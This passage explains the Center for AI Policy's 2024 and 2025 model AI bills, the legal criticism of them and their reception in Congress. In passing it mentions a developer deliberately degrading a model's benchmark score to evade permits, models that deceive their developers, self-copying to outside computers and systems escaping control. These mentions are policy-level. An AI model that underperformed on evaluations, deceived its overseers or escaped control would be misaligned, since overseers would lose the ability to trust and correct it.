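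The penalty for lowering a benchmark score had a similar flaw. A developer could have made a medium-concern model perform badly on purpose to keep it below the 80 percent score that triggered the permit system, while risking only a misdemeanor. Mowshowitz considered this at least as bad as lying on an application and wanted it to be a felony. Robins also thought the draft punished some potentially decisive violations too lightly.

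Mowshowitz was less troubled by the long prison sentences. The government would have had to prove that a defendant knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them, so he doubted that people who had done nothing seriously wrong would fear prison. He admitted ten years could be too much for an engineer who disregarded a permit condition, and hoped prosecutors would pursue the engineer's superiors instead. The draft's whistleblower protections would have made such cases easier to prove, since employees often know what their managers knew.

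Other offenses applied to people who don't develop frontier AI. Chilson wrote in Reason that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one registered AI chip without the required form would commit a crime. The agency's employees could also face prosecution if they "willfully and intentionally" refused to perform their duties. This could have stopped a hostile administration from quietly abandoning enforcement, but it could also have made staff afraid to use the discretion that the rest of the draft gave them.

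The cryptocurrency commentator Neeraj Agrawal wrote that an AI safety group wanted criminal liability for developers of open-source models. FXStreet's *AI safety group proposes criminal liability on developers* (2024) reported his comment alongside a fall in the prices of AI-related crypto tokens, though it described a drop in Bitcoin as the probable trigger. None of the listed offenses singled out open source, but a developer of a frontier model with open weights would have had little chance of getting a permit and could have faced prosecution for going ahead without one. Agrawal's claim was therefore accurate for the strongest open models but not for most others. CAIP's own communications director, Marc Ross, wrote in a LinkedIn summary that the draft would "clamp down on open-source models" and give the White House sweeping emergency powers.

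### Emergency powers

When CAIP released the draft, Green-Lowe said that the government had to be ready to intervene rapidly in an AI emergency. According to Mowshowitz, the president could declare an emergency over a risk to national security from AI and keep it in force for up to a year. Any longer emergency would need the approval of Congress. Once the president had declared one, the government could:

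- suspend permits and stop any activity related to frontier AI;
- require safety precautions;
- seize model weights and restrict access to hardware;
- order a general moratorium on frontier AI.

A final clause allowed any other action consistent with the statute that the administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk".

The administrator could also act before the president did, but the two sides disagreed about for how long. In Reason, Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe replied that Chilson had exaggerated the period, and that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Both statements could be accurate if the draft allowed an order of up to six months but required presidential approval after the second, in which case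 Chilson left out an important condition. Even two months is a long time for one appointed official to close an industry, although the FRONTIER Act of 2026 would allow a provisional order against a developer to last 45 days, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

By Green-Lowe's account, a halt the administrator ordered on March 1 would expire at the end of April unless the president stepped in. With a presidential declaration, it could continue into the following spring, when it would end unless Congress voted to extend it. CAIP's draft was therefore stricter than ordinary American emergency law. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew an emergency every year without a vote, and Congress can end one against the president's wishes only by overriding a veto.

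Chilson objected just as strongly to the draft's emergency powers. He described powers to seize and destroy hardware and software, and to post guards who could remove people from a building and take "full possession and control" of equipment. The administrator could also call on the FBI and the federal marshals. Outside emergencies, the agency could compel testimony, carry out raids and demand evidence for investigations that Chilson called speculative. The draft thus gave one official power over regulation, investigation and physical enforcement, whereas in most agencies the people who write the rules cannot also send guards into a company's data center.

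Mowshowitz said he hated states of emergency and knew that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency may create one in order to do so. But he asked what critics wanted a president to do about an AI system that immediately threatened national security, and whether the president should wait for Congress to pass a law. He thought presidents already had the power in practice to shut down such a system, and that it was worse to use it under another name. A reader of his post wondered whether the government would fire missiles at a company's data centers and argue about the legality later.

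Bullock and colleagues considered the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) the most promising sources of authority over frontier AI in existing law. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorize parts of President Biden's AI order. In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA, ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it did not allow the president to impose tariffs.

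Later that year the government used a 2018 export control law to issue a directive about a hosted AI model, which users access online without downloading. War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, called the legal basis shaky because it was unclear whether the law covered foreigners using a model on American servers. Legion LegalTech, a customer of the AI company Anthropic, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorized the directive. The magazine blamed the lack of a trusted process for evaluating the alleged danger and choosing a proportionate remedy.

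This episode supports Mowshowitz's view that a government will act even if Congress has not given it a suitable power. CAIP's draft would have set time limits and named the available measures, though its clause on "any other actions" would have weakened the protection offered by naming them.

### Congress and the agency's rules

Chilson's most specific complaint was that the draft's rulemaking section tried, in six paragraphs, to avoid "any potential checks from Congress or the courts." Mowshowitz had skipped this section on his first reading and relied on a summary by the chatbot Gemini. He gave Chilson credit for quoting the text, then went through it himself.

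The first of these paragraphs dealt with the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress. For a limited period, Congress can cancel the rule by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. A major rule normally cannot take effect for at least 60 days. The administrator in CAIP's draft could have skipped this wait by declaring that a delay would endanger security and notifying Congress in writing.

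Chilson said in Reason that the draft tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act. That overstates the clause's effect, because it expressly preserved Congress's power to disapprove a rule. The act already contains a similar exception, but only the president can use it, by executive order, while CAIP's draft would have given the power to an agency head.

Mowshowitz found the clause reasonable, partly because he thought a court could review the administrator's claim of danger. He may have been wrong, because the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it. A company could still have challenged the rule itself.

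The next paragraph of CAIP's draft was harder to defend. After Congress has disapproved a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorizes it. Under the draft, a new rule would not have counted as substantially the same if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. If Congress had rejected a rule requiring permits for every model above 10^25 FLOP as too strict, the agency could have issued a stricter one with a threshold 20 percent lower, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the administrator declared the matter urgent, the new rule could have taken effect at once, and Congress would have had to start the disapproval process again.

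CAIP argued that AI changes quickly, so a rule that looks like a rejected one may deal with a new situation. A fixed percentage would also have settled arguments about a vague phrase. Mowshowitz accepted that similar rules can differ in substance, but he called a 20 percent change to a penalty "clearly shenanigans" and said Chilson had a strong point. He proposed deleting the provision and instead requiring agencies to flag any new rule that might resemble a rejected one, which Congress could then either send back or accept the second time.

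The section also contains drafting errors. It cites the wrong section of the Congressional Review Act for the phrase "substantially the same," and another paragraph places the emergency powers in Section 11, which covers appeals, instead of Section 16. A congressional lawyer would have corrected these mistakes quickly. They lend a little support to the commentator Jeremiah Johnson, who called the bill incompetent, but correcting them would not resolve the objections to the 20 percent rule.

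### How courts would review the rules

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for cutting emissions from power plants. CAIP expected companies to raise the same objection to AI rules, so it wrote into the draft that Congress intended to delegate authority to address the major security risks of advanced AI by any of the methods in the act. The draft also tells courts to interpret the act broadly.

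Mowshowitz thought this wording should make readers uncomfortable, because it seemed designed to give the agency as much discretion as possible until Congress passed a new law. He also doubted that Congress could keep up with AI if it had to make every detailed decision itself. Chilson's best answer would be that having elected representatives make these decisions is worth the delay.

Several Supreme Court decisions since April 2024 affect how well the clause would work. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Court ruled that judges may no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute and must find the best reading themselves. They must still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given to an agency, so an explicit grant now matters more. The draft's statement that the agency could "make policy judgments regarding which safety measures are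 necessary" is such a grant.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Court rejected a challenge to a federal telephone subsidy program and kept its lenient test for delegations of power, under which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The aim of reducing major security risks would probably meet that test. But the Court read general wording narrowly in *Learning Resources*, rejecting the government's argument that a power to "regulate" imports included tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine. A court would therefore be more likely to uphold the measures that CAIP listed by name, such as seizing weights, than an unusual measure that rested only on the instruction to read the act broadly.

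CAIP also tried to change the standard of review, the test a court applies when someone challenges a rule. Courts usually set aside an agency's rule if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal authority. The draft required "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard of proof, before a court could weaken or cancel a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion. The evidence had to show either that weakening the rule would not pose major security risks or that the administrator had exceeded his authority.

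The first option would have required a company to prove that a more lenient rule was safe, which is very difficult for a technology whose risks nobody fully understands. The second would have treated the limits of the agency's authority as a question of evidence, although they are mainly a question of law. After *Loper Bright*, judges would be reluctant to give up their own judgment on that question. But that decision interpreted a statute, and Congress can set a different standard in a new one, within constitutional limits.

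Mowshowitz did not love the provision. His first instinct was that a judge would laugh at it, though according to Gemini, courts would respect it. He noted that it covered only stricter rules and still allowed some review, and he assumed that courts would strike down anything that went too far. But the limit to stricter rules is part of the problem Chilson described, because a company challenging a stricter rule would have faced a higher barrier than a safety group challenging a looser one.

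Together, these clauses support Chilson's criticism better than his remark that the draft was a "jobs program for doomers". A single appointee could have put a strict rule into force immediately, replaced it with a slightly different one if Congress objected, and defended it in court under a favorable standard. Mowshowitz replied that AI may move too fast for Congress, which justifies acting quickly at the start but doesn't explain why it should be harder for Congress to reverse the agency afterward. Robins thought any framework flexible enough for the unknown dangers of advanced AI would carry some risk of overreach, but said there were probably better ways to reduce that risk than those in the draft.

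### The severability clause

A severability clause sets out what happens to the rest of a law if a court finds part of it unconstitutional. Usually the rest stays in force. CAIP warned in its version that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. The rest of the act would stay in force unless keeping it would work against the goal of reducing major security risks. If striking out a provision would leave the act ineffective, courts "should amend that portion of the Act" to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution permitted.

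Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic of the draft, read this as a claim that AI was "too scary to follow the constitution" and that courts therefore could not strike down the law. Mowshowitz admitted that the clause looked bad at first, but on a second reading he decided that Mittelsteadt had misunderstood it. The second part was weaker than an ordinary severability clause because it could lead a court to strike down more of the law. The third part expressly accepted constitutional limits.

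Mittelsteadt's objection is more convincing if it is about who writes the law. If a court held that the permit panels could not constitutionally score a company's "reputation", a judge could delete the word, or perhaps interpret it narrowly to mean the company's safety record. But under CAIP's clause, the judge might have had to write a new criterion and decide which version would best reduce security risks. That is a legislator's job, and the Supreme Court has said, for example in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), that it will not rewrite a law to make it constitutional.

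Mowshowitz was willing to give courts this job. His example was the 2012 Affordable Care Act case, in which the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to buy health insurance as a tax. If the justices had decided it was not a tax, he would have liked them to be able to turn it into one, because Congress could change the law again. He acknowledged that the American system does not allow this by default and that he might be misunderstanding something. In practice, courts would probably have ignored the third part and applied the rest.

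### Prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that prevents speech before it takes place, and courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. Mowshowitz responded by joking about critics who raise false alarms over every bill. He complained that nobody offered calibrated warnings that distinguished plainly unconstitutional bills from doubtful ones. His complaint was fair, but it did not answer Duffield's objection.

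The objection has some legal support. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated the source code of encryption software as speech and held that the government's export licensing rules for it were a prior restraint. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. A researcher who wanted to publish a model's code could have made a similar argument against CAIP's permits. Courts are especially suspicious of licensing systems that let officials choose whom to favor, so the power of the draft's panels to score an applicant's reputation would have been an obvious target.

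*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing system for AI can be legally and constitutionally sound. It compares the federal approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants with permits to train a model, release its weights or give customers access to it. The comparison works best for training and for running a commercial service, which look more like operating dangerous machinery than publishing an opinion. It is less helpful for releasing code or weights, because people can claim that this is publishing, which they can't claim about an aircraft.

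National security might justify some restrictions even on speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted the government's concern about the collection of Americans' data, which was unrelated to the videos' content. Similar reasoning could support a permit system aimed at what a model can do. Duffield therefore overstated the case against the system as a whole by using the word "abjectly," but the rules on publishing code and weights might well have failed in court.

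## How congressional offices received the draft, 2024 to early 2025

No member of Congress introduced the 2024 CAIP draft. On the day of its release, the news service Politico Pro described it as "so far without any congressional sponsors", according to the online post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The draft still had no sponsors a year later, when CAIP replaced it with a new version. Congressional staff kept meeting with CAIP, and Green-Lowe said three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills.

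Most of the evidence about these meetings comes from Green-Lowe, who described them in May 2025 while asking for donations to keep CAIP open, which gave him an obvious reason to make the group look influential. Apparently no congressional staffer has said on the record how an office judged the draft. The best checks on his account are lobbying records, press interviews with members of Congress, and the bills those members introduced.

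### Meetings with staff

CAIP counted 406 congressional meetings between its founding in June 2023 and May 2025, including meetings in the ten months before it released its draft. Green-Lowe said it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, for half an hour. That group must have been small, because at that rate 406 meetings over two years would cover only about 50 people. CAIP's two lobbyists were trying to cover 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

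Many of these meetings were probably introductions. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. He admitted that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because refusing would cause offense. But he said CAIP had met repeatedly with legislative directors and committee counsels who asked for its advice. Another advocate, who had worked on AI policy in Washington since 2018, was more skeptical of such meetings in general, having found that the least powerful members are the easiest to see and that their staff are skilled at making visitors feel heard.

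One of the staff's most common questions was what some other group thought of CAIP's policy. Most offices want to back bills that can pass, and a bill's chances depend partly on who supports or opposes it. Staff also asked which part of the public CAIP represented and whom it had consulted about its legislation. Green-Lowe said CAIP lost credibility when it had nobody assigned to build the relationships needed to answer these questions well. This admission is easier to believe than the successes he reported, although it also supported his argument that donors should pay for a staff of ten.

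An advocate from another AI safety group who briefed congressional staff said many offices had asked for draft legislation, preferably a short version. CAIP's draft was long, but CAIP released it with a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer (Center for AI Policy, 2024).

According to Green-Lowe, offices' reactions depended heavily on which policy CAIP raised. When CAIP brought up a ban or pause on superintelligence research, it got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, which is why it did not ask for the kind of ban that others later proposed. When it brought up mandatory security audits, staff were respectful and interested, and CAIP got invitations to return and meetings with more senior staff. This account is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how offices received the 2024 draft, which relied mainly on government permits. Audits did not become CAIP's main tool until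 the 2025 rewrite, and staff who responded well to them may never have considered the permit system.

Public statements by members suggest that even sympathetic offices were far from ready to sponsor a licensing law. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree who co-chaired the House task force on AI, had signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), he said he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. According to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he told Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough to write a law and that he needed to know what harm the law would prevent.

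Senate leaders were no more eager. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's bipartisan road map for AI legislation came out in May 2024, a month after CAIP's draft. Green-Lowe later complained that neither the road map nor a second congressional report on AI contained draft legislation that would seriously address existential risks. Roll Call's reporting supports him on this point, since it found that the road map and its accompanying material mentioned those risks only once.

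### Edits and endorsements

Green-Lowe gave only general examples of the edits the three offices had accepted, such as giving a safety office more power, keeping safety officials financially independent, or assigning new powers to a part of the government able to use them well. None of the bills passed. He described the members as fairly senior and influential on AI but would not name them.

Green-Lowe's account is unverified, but it fits the way the Center for AI Policy worked, since its *Bill Endorsements* page invites offices to send in draft legislation for discreet comments. His claim concerns improvements to other people's bills, and he did not say that any office had copied a passage from the model bill.

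The endorsements are easier to verify because sponsors published them. The same page lists seven such bills, including Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a Senate bill on AI security by Mark Warner and Thom Tillis. Green-Lowe counted about a dozen endorsed bills but only three official press releases that quoted CAIP. The difference between seven and three may be because the House Science Committee linked to CAIP's endorsements of several bills, and because Grassley's bill seems to have been introduced after Green-Lowe wrote.

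CAIP was the only organization listed as an endorser of Representative Yadira Caraveo's bill to spend $5 million on procedures for checking the customers of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe was dismayed that no other group had endorsed it, because he thought Congress would take the silence as a sign that experts did not care. A sponsor gives up nothing by listing an endorser, so the listing shows only that the office thought CAIP's name would help, or at least do no harm.

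Most of the bills CAIP supported were far milder than its own. Nine days after releasing its draft, the group welcomed a bill by Commerce Committee chair Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues (*CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2024). It also praised House measures to teach students about AI, fund research on trustworthy systems and improve voluntary standards (*CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee*). It then organized a letter from twelve groups asking congressional leaders to pass bills that had already cleared committees (*Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*). In 2025 it still hoped members would reintroduce some of the bills the Senate Commerce Committee had approved.

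Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed, later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask whether they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed language from CAIP's survey of candidates. This is better evidence of CAIP's influence than an anonymous edit because anyone with both texts could check it, but it concerns a letter, not a bill. Several offices also invited CAIP to propose AI safety measures for the annual defense and spending bills. CAIP submitted fifteen proposals, which were still undecided in May 2025.

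### The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework and bill

The closest Senate equivalent to CAIP's draft appeared a week later. On April 16, 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent Senate leaders a letter with a two-page framework attached. They wanted federal oversight of the most advanced models to prevent their use in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. On December 19, they and Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

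| | 2024 CAIP draft | April 2024 framework | December 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Registration from 10^24 FLOP; permits for high-concern systems | Above 10^26 FLOP, if general-purpose or meant for certain sensitive fields | Above 10^26 FLOP, with a similar test of purpose |
| Overseer | A new agency | Four options, including the Commerce Department and a new agency | A new office in the Commerce Department |
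| Before training | Permit for high-concern systems | Notice to the overseer | No notice or permit, but testing and security standards apply |
| Before release | Permit for high-concern systems | License, with tiers based on risk | Evaluation and notice; an official may prohibit release |
| Misalignment | Evidence of robust alignment counts toward a permit | Left out of the evaluation | Required tests may not cover it as a separate risk |
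| Lawsuits by injured people | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| Emergency powers | Yes | Not mentioned | None |

The senators' threshold was a hundred times higher than the one at which the duties in CAIP's draft began. But their framework, like CAIP's draft, required a license before release. A low-risk model might have received a license for open-source release, while a riskier one could have been released only to vetted customers or a limited part of the public.

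By December, the senators had replaced the license with a power to block a model's release. The developer would run an evaluation designed by the new office, comparing the threats a person could create with the model and without it. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, calls this evaluation a "take-home test". After the developer submitted the results, an Under Secretary of Commerce would have up to 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release if the safeguards were inadequate. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each of which could take a further 90 days.

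Hassan's office described this as a presumption of approval. If the agency did nothing, the model could go ahead, whereas a licensing law would keep it off the market. The sponsors' text does not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish. If a company filed its notice on June 1 and published the model's weights on June 2, a prohibition in late August would be useless, since anyone could already have downloaded the weights. The Commerce Department could have closed this gap by setting a waiting period in its regulations.

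A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could still have gone to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could have brought penalties of up to $1 million a day. Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would have had to check foreign customers' identities, and owners of the largest data centers would have had to report the centers' locations. CAIP's draft also included hardware monitoring.

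CAIP's draft and the senators' framework differed most in how they treated misalignment. CAIP's draft addressed whether a system would act as intended, whoever was using it, while the senators were concerned with people who misuse a system. In May 2024, in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked the senators to cover autonomous systems that are hard to control even when well-meaning people use them. The senators' bill instead added radiological threats to the list of covered risks and barred the new office from requiring evaluations for any risk not on it.

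Advocates disagreed about whether the bill covered misaligned AI. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, wrote that it would guard against both "misuse and misalignment". Green-Lowe later said the bill made no provision for misaligned AI. His account is closer to the text, because the bill's definition of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" only in connection with the listed weapons and cyber risks. A model that tried to launch a cyberattack on its own might therefore have failed the test, but the test would not have covered a model that deceived its developer for some other purpose. The office would also have studied new risks every two years, but it could only have reported them to Congress.

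No public document links CAIP to the framework or the bill. The senators' letter does not mention the group, and it takes the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order. Its footnotes cite sources consulted in February 2024 and, in one case, December 2023. Romney said the senators had spent "the last several months" on the framework, according to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper. A draft released on April 9 could hardly have inspired a framework published on April 16, though the senators' staff might have heard CAIP's ideas earlier, since the group had been promoting licensing since 2023.

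When the bill appeared, Hassan's office credited the senators' own framework, and Moran mentioned feedback from industry, government and "other stakeholders", which could include CAIP or almost anyone else. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) praised the bill warmly without claiming that CAIP had any part in writing it. It also gave the new office's head the wrong title, Assistant Secretary, which does not suggest close involvement in the drafting. The shared ideas do not establish that CAIP influenced the bill, and the senators moved further from CAIP's approach between April and December.

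### Why nobody sponsored the draft

The Romney bill helps distinguish between the possible explanations. It came before the same Congress as CAIP's draft, in the same election year and amid the same industry lobbying, yet five senators sponsored it. The clearest difference is that it proposed much less. It included no training permits, private lawsuits or emergency powers, and it applied to far fewer models.

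Other evidence suggests that the draft was severe. Mowshowitz reported that Duffield, the Cato Institute critic, also called it "outlandish" and "unprecedented". Green-Lowe himself considered any binding requirement on American developers to be at the very edge of what Congress would discuss. Even the senators who had favored licensing in April had dropped the idea by December.

But the comparison is imperfect, because Romney and his colleagues had developed their own proposal and did not need an outside group to persuade them. Romney was also retiring, so he had no campaign to worry about. The draft's severity does not fully explain why no office introduced a softer version, since the Center for AI Policy had offered to help adapt portions of it to each office's needs.

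Green-Lowe blamed the failure of the bills CAIP had edited on the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025 and passed unusually few laws. Wars, leadership fights and budget disputes took up much of its time. The stalled Congress is a good explanation for why bills died, but it does little to explain why nobody introduced the draft, because a member can introduce a bill that has no prospect of a vote. The Romney bill's sponsors, for example, introduced it about two weeks before the Congress ended, when it had almost no chance of a vote, and the policy database AGORA (2024) lists it as defunct. Still, the lack of progress may have discouraged offices that only wanted to support bills likely to pass.

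CAIP's inexperience probably mattered more at the beginning than later. Much of the original volunteer team, which had no political background, left soon after the first professional hires in the winter of 2023. Green-Lowe had to run the organization and recruit its staff while he was still writing the legislation. The drafting errors in the 2024 text are consistent with the work of a small, overstretched team.

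CAIP had experienced lobbyists who could get meetings. Legis1, a lobbying tracker, reports that CAIP spent $483,720 on lobbying between late 2023 and early 2025, and that one of its lobbyists, Brian Waldrip, had more than 16 years of experience in the House. Legis1 says that CAIP used only its own staff, but ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists several other people, including a former chief of staff to two House members, so the group may also have hired outside lobbyists. However, CAIP lacked an organized constituency that could make sponsoring the bill worthwhile for a member. Its first in-person grassroots event, which brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, was not until February 2025.

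Suspicion about the AI safety movement's donors also made CAIP's work harder. According to Brendan Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, critics saw the lobbying by CAIP and the Center for AI Safety as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. CAIP took no money from AI companies, but it had to overcome this impression while asking for rules that might have kept small developers out of the market.

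Companies that opposed licensing had far more money. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. IBM's privacy chief said at a Schumer briefing that the country did not need AI licensing. Roll Call reported that IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million on federal lobbying in 2023. That is more than eleven times what Legis1 recorded for CAIP over a longer period, though IBM's figure covers many subjects besides AI.

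ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's campaign with the lack of movement on AI regulation. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people lobbying on AI in 2023, but they worked for all kinds of clients, and there is no public record of a company lobbying against CAIP's draft. The draft had no sponsor, so it posed little immediate threat to any company.

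Companies did not reject every idea in the draft. In *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, CAIP accused large technology firms of trying to block all mandatory safeguards. IBM, however, opposed licensing but wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they caused. An office could have taken up a version of CAIP's liability rules without directly contradicting IBM, though strict liability would have gone well beyond IBM's general support for lawsuits. Industry opposition therefore explains the resistance to permits better than it explains why the whole draft was neglected.

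CAIP may not have expected a sponsor soon. In his letter to Reason, Green-Lowe called it "crucial" that Congress pass the draft swiftly, but he later said he had not been especially optimistic. His later statement could be self-serving, since the bill had failed, but it fits CAIP's plan to have legislation ready for a crisis.

The 2024 election made quick action less likely. Romney told Roll Call in June that his own proposal would probably not pass that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. The draft still had no sponsor in the spring of 2025, when the election was no longer an obstacle. By then Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, and Green-Lowe thought that many opposed AI rules because they disliked regulation in general and wanted to reject everything associated with Biden. He said the Republican staffers he met were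 not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position.

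## The 2025 redraft and the end of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) rewrote its model bill for the Republican government that took office in January 2025. The Responsible AI Act of 2025 gave private auditors much of the work that the 2024 draft had assigned to federal officials, and it covered far fewer companies. Green-Lowe called it more "Republican-friendly". CAIP released it on April 29, 2025, and ran out of money within weeks, so it had little time to gauge Republican support for the bill.

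CAIP had already tried this approach in March, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), Green-Lowe supported the administration's goal of American leadership in AI and presented compulsory outside audits as a matter of national security. The 2024 draft had allowed the agency to require audits, but the 2025 redraft centered on them.

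### How the 2025 draft worked

The new draft would have applied only to the largest general-purpose AI systems. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited uses. Any other developer would need a permit before releasing a model. To get one, it would have to convince independent auditors that its safeguards could prevent a catastrophe. A small federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could require more safeguards or refuse the permit.

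Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion training a model, and an auditor certifies its safeguards without testing whether the model could copy itself to outside computers. If the office's staff notice the omission, they can withhold the permit until someone runs the test. Under the 2024 draft, a panel of officials would have judged the application itself, and the company would have needed permission before training.

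| | 2024 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Registration from 10^24 FLOP; permits for high-concern systems | Developers that spend at least $1 billion on training general-purpose systems |
| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment |
| Who judges the safeguards | Panels of officials, helped by private evaluators | Independent auditors, with a federal office reviewing their work |
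| Hardware | Permits for high-concern hardware; by Chilson's account, a form for the sale of even one registered chip | Security and customer checks at the largest data centers; reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 AI chips in a quarter |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Yes, with strict liability except for honest mistakes | Only by groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damages |
| Lawsuits by the government | Yes | Yes, over major security risks |
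| Emergency powers | Up to a year for the president; by Green-Lowe's account, two months for the administrator alone | Immediate action against a system that is causing a catastrophe or escaping control; compensation for innocent parties |

The $1 billion exemption addressed Mowshowitz's objection that the old compute threshold was too low. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A developer could have spent several times that amount and still been exempt under the 2025 draft.

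As chips get cheaper, a fixed spending threshold covers fewer models, while a fixed compute threshold covers more. If the price of computing halves, a model that once cost $1.2 billion to train costs $600 million and falls below the $1 billion threshold, though it is no less dangerous. Spending is also harder to measure than compute, because regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, researchers' salaries and chips that a company designs for itself. CAIP's announcement didn't specify whether the $1 billion referred to a single model or to everything a developer spent on training.

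The loss of the training permit was a larger concession. Green-Lowe said CAIP worried most about bioweapons, the gradual loss of human power, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a company before it had released anything or applied for a permit. Thieves could also steal a finished model while it awaited its audit. The security rules for data centers would have reduced the risk of theft, and the emergency powers might have helped with a runaway system, but officials would no longer have had a routine chance to stop a dangerous project before release.

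For hardware, CAIP replaced permits with minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity at the largest data centers, which would also have had to check who their customers were. A wholesaler would have had to report only if it sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. It could have sold 99 every quarter, or 396 a year, without reporting, but this gap is small because a frontier training run uses many thousands of chips.

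Green-Lowe wanted these reports to show officials who was accumulating chips and why. A team of government analysts would have used them to follow trends and advise other agencies. He also wanted the government to be able to pause AI development, though he said CAIP was not asking for a pause. He thought that without a list of data centers and a trained staff, officials would need at least several months to begin enforcing one. Someone who opposed a pause could have objected to the reporting rules for this reason.

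The liability rules became much narrower. A hospital chain that lost $200 million because of a faulty AI agent could not have used the new private right of action alone, but five such chains might have been able to sue together because their combined losses would reach the $1 billion threshold. Victims with smaller losses would have had to rely on existing law or hope that the federal government sued on the public's behalf. CAIP kept joint and several liability for catastrophes that a developer, a plug-in maker and a user had caused together. A deployment permit would not have protected a developer from these lawsuits.

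In its announcement, CAIP promised a "standard of care", a concept from negligence law, and did not mention strict liability. But a few weeks later, Green-Lowe was still encouraging people to draft strict liability laws for all fifty states.

The emergency powers were meant for crises that develop over days or weeks. Green-Lowe acknowledged that some dangers would grow slowly enough for Congress to pass an ordinary law, and others so fast that no government could respond. The new promise to compensate innocent parties made the powers fairer. If officials shut down a data center because one customer had lost control of a model, another customer who lost weeks of unrelated work could claim compensation. But officials would have had to decide who was innocent, which is harder to judge for the data center's owner than for its other customers.

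CAIP admitted in its *Model Legislation* that the draft was still ambitious compared with what members of Congress were discussing, but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. Green-Lowe thought the draft would catch many of the flaws most likely to cause an accidental catastrophe in the next few years, but that it could not guarantee safety or permanently prevent companies from deploying superintelligence.

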